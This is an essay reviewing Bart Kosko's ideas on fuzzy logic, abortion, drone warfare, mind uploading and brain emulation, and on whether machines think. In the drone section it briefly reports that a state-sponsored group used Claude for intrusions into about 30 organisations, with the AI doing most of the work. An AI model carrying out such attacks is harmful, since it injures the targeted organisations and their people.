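Kosko's fuzzy Coase theorem depends on the same trust in private choice. According to the theorem, bargaining gives approximately efficient results when it costs little and rights are mostly clear. Suppose bargaining is free, a man would pay up to $30 to play the drums, and his neighbour would pay up to $50 for quiet. If he has the right to play, she can pay him $40 to stop. If she has the right to quiet, he won't pay enough to buy it from her. The house ends up quiet in both cases. Now suppose he has the right to play and bargaining costs $25 in time and trouble. A deal would create only $20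 of value, so the drumming continues, but the loss is smaller than the cost of bargaining. Kosko's "approximately" is therefore reasonable for two neighbours, but less so for a factory and 10,000 neighbours, where small bargaining costs add up and a few people can hold out for more money. Ordinary economics explains both results without fuzzy sets.

### A curve for the start of life

Fuzzy logic is more useful in the abortion debate, because people disagree about a borderline. Kosko thinks both sides are mistaken to look for the moment when life begins. He would instead draw a curve (pp. 75–76) on which a fetus is 0 percent alive at or just before conception and 100 percent alive at or near birth. In between, it is both alive and not alive to some degree.

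The answer depends heavily on the choice of curve. On a straight line across a 40-week pregnancy, a fetus at 20 weeks is 50 percent alive. If the curve follows the chance of surviving outside the womb, the figure is about zero at 20 weeks and passes 90 percent by about 28 weeks. More measurements of the fetus would not show which curve is right. "Alive" is also an odd word to use here, since biologists on both sides agree that an embryo is living tissue, and people disagree about when it has the moral claims of a person.

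A doctor needs to know whether an abortion is legal today. Kosko's air conditioner can blend two partly true rules into a speed of 47 revolutions per minute because a motor can run at any speed, but a doctor must either perform an abortion or not. To get a yes or no from the curve, lawmakers must pick a cut-off. With the straight line and a cut-off of 50 percent, the limit is 20 weeks, which is a hard line again. Kosko concedes this when he says that you or the state can draw the line anywhere from conception to birth.

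The law can still use degrees in other ways. It can require stronger reasons as a pregnancy goes on, and many European countries do this by allowing abortion on request in the early weeks and only for serious medical reasons later. Long before Kosko wrote, the US Supreme Court combined a curve with cut-offs in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). It held that the state's interest in potential life grows as pregnancy advances and becomes strong enough to justify a ban once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Fuzzy thinking is useful here because several small steps follow a curve better than one big one and avoid treating two nearly identical cases as complete opposites.

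Even so, the curve isn't neutral. Someone who believes that an embryo has a full right to life from conception will reject a curve that starts at zero. The curve also covers only the fetus and leaves out the pregnant woman. Kosko asks, in libertarian terms, whether the fetus owns itself, but on that view the woman owns herself too. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if a fetus were fully a person, it would not necessarily have a right to use a woman's body. If she is right, abortion could be permissible even at 100 percent on the curve.

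Kosko's August 2001 article "Fuzzy Life" warned that President Bush's policy on stem cells could drag *Roe* backward. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. More than a dozen states then banned nearly all abortions, several others drew a line at about six weeks, and a few had no time limit. The line now depended on where a woman lived.

### Smart wars

Kosko expected computer-guided weapons to carry the world across a "fuzzy threshold" after which, for the first time in military history, attacking would cost less than defending (p. 130). He thought the high cost of attacking had helped keep the world stable. But he did not expect the causes of war to change, because the essence of war would still be "the will to kill" (p. 134).

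The historical part is wrong, because attack had been cheaper than defence before. In the 1490s French cannon quickly broke Italian walls that had taken years to build. During the Cold War it was generally cheaper to add nuclear warheads than to build defences that could stop them, one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Defenders sometimes caught up, as when Italian engineers responded to the cannon by building low, thick walls.

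Drone attacks have since provided some strong evidence for Kosko's view. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases. Ukraine said they hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the figure at about 20, with perhaps ten destroyed. Even on the lower count, drones worth a few thousand dollars at most wrecked bombers worth many millions. The costs of air defence can be just as lopsided. A Russian long-range attack drone costs very roughly $35,000, while a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much.

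But defenders can use cheap drones too. By late 2025 Ukraine was shooting down attack drones with small interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and it takes three to bring down a $35,000 drone, the defender spends about a quarter of what the attacker does. Drones also monitor the front line so closely that troops can hardly cross open ground, and Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 despite enormous losses.

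Kosko also expected the fighting to move "from our atoms to our bits". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. This automation cuts the cost of skilled labour, which used to limit how many targets a group could attack at once. It helps defenders for the same reason. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Defenders still have to install each repair on every machine, because an attacker can get in through any machine they miss.

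Fuzzy logic doesn't help forecast any of this, since the outcome depends on prices, production and how fast each side adapts. But it does suit the result, because the claim that "attack is cheaper than defence" was partly true by the end of 2025. It held for a surprise raid on parked bombers but not for an army trying to cross a field.

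## Chip minds and machine thinking since 2001

Two years after the hardback, Kosko wrote about chip minds in the Los Angeles Times. His own list gives the article's title as "Chips, Lacking the Design Flaws of Brains, Will Lift Minds From Here to Eternity" and its date as 9 July 2001. Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants to be loved, had just opened, and Kosko thought it had the future backwards. In extracts quoted by Finney (2001), in *Kosko on AI in L.A. Times*, he predicts that giving people the strengths of computers will prove much easier than giving computers the strengths of people.

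Kosko complained that brains are wet and randomly wired, need sugar, oxygen and sleep, and risk strokes. He predicted that chips would match the brain's raw processing power by around 2020 and exceed it forever after. A chip mind would never forget anything and could create a virtual world just by imagining it. Foresight Institute's *LA Times columnist favors uploading* quotes his conclusion that chips are destiny, rather than brains, robots or biology.

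### A second that lasts 32 years

Kosko's chip minds would live in "nanotime", running millions or billions of times faster than a brain. At a million times brain speed, one second for a brain would be 11.6 days for a chip mind, and at a billion times it would be about 32 years. Kosko wrote that a second would equal "years or even decades", but that holds only near the top of his range, because even one year requires a speed-up of about 32 million times.

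The programmer Hal Finney posted the extracts to the email list of the extropians, a transhumanist circle of the 1990s and early 2000s. He objected that nobody would want a brain running billions of times faster while the body stayed at its old speed. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which would feel like more than two days to a mind running a million times faster. Kosko had written that a robot with a chip mind would see ordinary people frozen like clay models. The robot's own arm would look almost as frozen, because motors can't move a million times faster either. Finney concluded that Kosko must be describing an upload, not a chip in a living body.

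This is a problem for gradual replacement. As long as a patient's brain still has living tissue, the chips have to keep pace with it, so nanotime could begin only after the last swap. The patient would then face the kind of abrupt change the operation was meant to avoid, unless the surgeons raised the speed slowly.

Nanotime also conflicts with Kosko's promise that chip minds could reach all knowledge at the speed of light. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel to a computer 3,000 kilometres away and back. To a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, each wait for an answer would feel like more than five hours. To one running a billion times faster, it would feel like more than seven months.

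In *Kosko on AI in L.A. Times*, a reply on the same list, Allsop (2001) accused Kosko of confusing how fast hardware switches with how the passage of time feels. The distinction is fair, but it may not matter much in practice, because someone who had 11.6 days' worth of thoughts in a second would have good reason to call that second long, however it felt.

### Was 2020 the right year?

Kosko's date was close, at least for raw speed. Engineers measure this in FLOP/s, the number of basic calculations with decimal numbers that a machine can do per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten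 of them would have reached that speed. In 2022, a single Nvidia H100 reached about 10¹⁵.

But Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. One V100 was ten times faster than the low figure requires, but the high figure would have taken a thousand of them. These figures are for matching what a brain can do, which is easier than reproducing a particular brain. For the harder task, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s in their 2008 roadmap, depending on how much biological detail matters. If computing power doubles every two years, getting from the bottom of that range to the top takes 50 doublings, or a century.

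Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one mind at normal speed, running it in nanotime, a million times faster, would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 575 machines like El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024. Memory has grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading Japanese machine of 2004 but only 540 times the memory, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Kosko himself has become more cautious about hardware. In Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Digital Advancements / Bigfoot Insights* (2025), he says that silicon chips are nearing their physical limits and that further progress may need chips that compute with light.

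The larger problem is that a fast chip contains nothing of anybody's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues, following the roadmap, separate a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

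Gradual replacement is slightly easier. Each chip only has to match the inputs and outputs of the piece it replaces, and if the pieces are small, the whole brain keeps most of its internal causes. But neurons change as they learn, so the chip also has to change as the tissue would have. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for a human brain but leave out the long-term changes behind learning, without which a mind couldn't form new memories.

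### Brains in slices

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on scan-and-copy, and most later research on whole brain emulation has supported that approach. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) describes how it might work in about 2110. Doctors anaesthetise a woman and pump fixatives through her blood vessels, which glue the molecules of her brain in place and kill her. They replace the water in the tissue with plastic resin and bake it hard. Diamond knives cut the block into strips a tenth of a millimetre thick. Electron microscopes photograph the surface of each strip, an ion beam burns away the top five nanometres, and the cycle repeats 20,000 times until the strip is gone. A computer works out the wiring from the pictures and runs the result in a robot body.

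Kosko wanted to avoid this binary shock. Hayworth thinks the worry is mistaken because he identifies a person with stored memories and skills. He considers unbroken awareness one of the demands that needlessly complicate uploading.

Anatomists have made progress in mapping the brain's wiring. They mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and in 2024 a large team published a map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. Checking the fly map by hand took 33 person-years. In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of the brain in detail. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly a millionth of a brain, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

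Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could scan a whole mouse brain in about four years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so scanning one in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

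A brain map still has to be turned into a working model. Computer models of the worm now reproduce some of its simple movements. One group turned the fly map into a model of the whole brain, which correctly predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming. The LessWrong post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* points out that this model used very simple neurons and had no body. The model's first author has since joined Eon Systems, which aims to emulate human brains. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the fly researcher John Tuthill is encouraged by such models but notes that most have predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained.

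Scientists in China have used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. The run showed that the hardware can handle a model of that size, but the model is not a copy of any person's brain. It also ran far slower than a living brain, and nowhere near nanotime. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a real human emulation a few decades away.

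Kosko's route depends on the harder half of this science, because a surgeon who replaces living tissue has to know what each piece does while it is still working. Researchers who map a dead brain can preserve it in resin and image it over years. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, mostly with methods too slow to catch every signal. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1 percent of the brain.

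### Signals out and signals in

The extropians also argued about whether a chip could exchange anything meaningful with a brain. Finney thought Kosko had said too little about how hard it would be to make memories on a chip feel normal. J. R. Molloy (2001) replied that the connection itself was a lesser problem than the fact that nobody knew how the brain computes. Molloy compared moving data into a brain to moving files between two different kinds of computer without understanding either.

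Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, suggested two ways round this. One was to link one human brain to another, since they share a basic language and might adapt to each other. He also thought emotions could serve as a Rosetta stone for memories, because emotions are easier to identify and have to connect with abstract thoughts. Nobody has yet decoded memories in this way.

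A subscriber who posted as Party of Citizens (2001) drew the most useful distinction between signals that leave the brain and signals that enter it. Signals leaving the brain could already control a computer. Finney had described Johnny Ray, a 63-year-old from Georgia who could barely move after a stroke. Surgeons put tiny glass cones with gold contacts into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he learned to steer a cursor. At first he had to imagine moving his arm. Later, doctors asked what he felt as he moved the cursor, and he typed "nothing".

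Party of Citizens expected the British engineer Kevin Warwick to find out whether an encyclopedia on a chip would give its owner instant knowledge. Ziana Astralos (2001) replied that Warwick had a much more modest plan, which was for him and his wife to have chips put in their arms.

Implants have become much better at reading signals from the brain. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with up to 97 percent accuracy. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had put its implant into about 20 people by early 2026. Each implant has 1,024 electrodes, so even with one electrode per neuron, covering a human brain would take 84 million implants.

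Sending signals into the brain remains cruder than reading them out. Cochlear implants have given some hearing to more than a million people, and in 2021 a team in Pittsburgh showed that a paralysed man could use a robot arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch. These devices deliver sensations, which the brain learns to interpret, but none has delivered factual knowledge. Kosko still expects "knowledge downloads", and in Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Science of the Future / Incredible Near-Death Experience* (2020) he worried about who would control them. He warned that people who rent memory on a chip could be left with a "big hole" in their consciousness, like stroke patients, if their subscription runs out.

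Researchers have demonstrated a few small steps of gradual replacement:

- **One cell.** In 2000 a group in San Diego wired an electronic neuron into the small circuit that drives a lobster's stomach, where it stood in for a disabled cell and restored the rhythm.
- **One function in an animal.** In 2011 a team that included engineers at Kosko's own university read signals from one part of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, calculated what the next part should send and stimulated it to match. When a drug impaired the rats' memory, they remembered which lever to press with the device on and forgot with it off.
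- **Help with human memory.** In 2018 the same researchers used a similar method in epilepsy patients and improved their scores on a short-term memory test by about 35 percent.

The rat experiment comes close to the button that Moravec gave his patient, but the brain tissue was still in place and the device handled only one narrow task. No one has replaced a healthy piece of an animal's brain with a chip that does all of that piece's work and keeps learning. No one has begun the later steps either, in which a second chip must work with the first, and so on through the brain.

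### Do machines think?

Yudkowsky was right when he ended his 2001 reply with "AI is still faster". Contrary to Kosko's prediction, by 2026 computers had become far more like people than people had become like computers.

In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Kosko (2015) argues that machines "approximate functions", or turn inputs into outputs, rather than think. A calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3, and a trained neural network turns a photograph into the probability that your face is in it. The network learns by backpropagation, a method from the 1970s and 1980s that adjusts each of its internal numbers to reduce the error. Another popular method, k-means clustering, sorts data into groups and dates from the 1960s.

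Kosko points out that both are special cases of one statistical procedure, expectation-maximization. It uses the current settings to estimate whatever is missing from the data, picks new settings that make the data more probable, and repeats. Like a climber in fog, it usually reaches the top of the nearest hill but not always the highest one. Kosko says AI has improved because computers climb faster, and he considers such machines unlikely to "wake up one day" and take over the world.

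It is hard at first to see how Kosko can also believe in minds on chips. A chip that replaces a neuron also turns inputs into outputs by doing sums. Kosko writes of training a network that "At no one step or sweep does any intelligence or thought occur." The same is true of a single neuron firing. His own treatment of the heap implies that a heap can exist even though no one grain makes it a heap.

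On the most charitable reading, Kosko thinks a mind depends on how a system works inside. A chip mind would inherit a person's circuits, with their feedback loops and memories, while a face detector has only learned to give the right answers. He does say that backpropagation doesn't resemble how real synapses learn. The distinction is close to the one between emulation and simulation. This reading makes his two positions consistent, but it means he can't dismiss machine thought merely because machines approximate functions, since his chips would do that too.

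His claim about old algorithms has held up less well, though part of it is still true. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Its central operation, attention, lets each word in a passage draw on the other words by different amounts. The result is a weighted average, similar to the blend of rules in a fuzzy controller. Transformers still learn by backpropagation, and Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* shows that a language model's direct output is a table of probabilities for the next word, which fits Kosko's description exactly.

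But better methods have mattered a lot. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, while circuit density doubles only every two years in Kosko's version of Moore's law. Epoch also found that growth in computing power contributed even more to progress than better methods did. Much of that growth came from companies buying more chips as well as faster ones.

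Kosko has hardly changed his mind. In Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Neural Learning* (2023), he calls language models black boxes built on an old-fashioned neural network and says that they can't tell users how confident they are. The claim about confidence was too strong, since OpenAI had reported four months earlier that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the last stage of training, and less closely afterward. In Coast to Coast AM's *AI* (2026), from 1 January, he still describes conversational AI as pattern recognition without understanding, though he grants it "stupid accuracy" and expects AI agents to give ordinary people expert help. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the image-recognition networks in Kosko's essay, is also unimpressed by language models but draws the opposite lesson. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to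 AI* (2026), he thinks human-like intelligence will need a new approach.

Kosko had been bolder in the book. On page 215, in the Goodreads extracts, he predicts that machines will augment or displace scientists, and that the digital age will cross a new frontier when a machine first discovers a law of physics, sociology or information theory. He compares this to the first time a child has a good idea that the parents missed.

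That moment has come in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the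 late 1970s that some algebraic expressions take too many additions and multiplications to compute efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

One could still describe Claude as approximating a function that turns a problem into a proof, but the same description fits a human mathematician, so it no longer separates machines from people. Claude also could not have simply recognised the answer, because nobody had one. Kosko might reply with a remark he quotes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that plain hill climbing can look like sudden "insight" from another level. If so, human insight might also be hill climbing.

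Laws of information theory are theorems, so proofs like these come close to fulfilling that part of the forecast. Physics is different because, as Kosko writes on page 184, "You cannot prove a fact." Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a new law of nature also has to agree with measurements. Machines have begun testing hypotheses by experiment too. In 2009 a British laboratory robot called Adam proposed which genes in yeast produce certain enzymes, ran the experiments itself and got several right.
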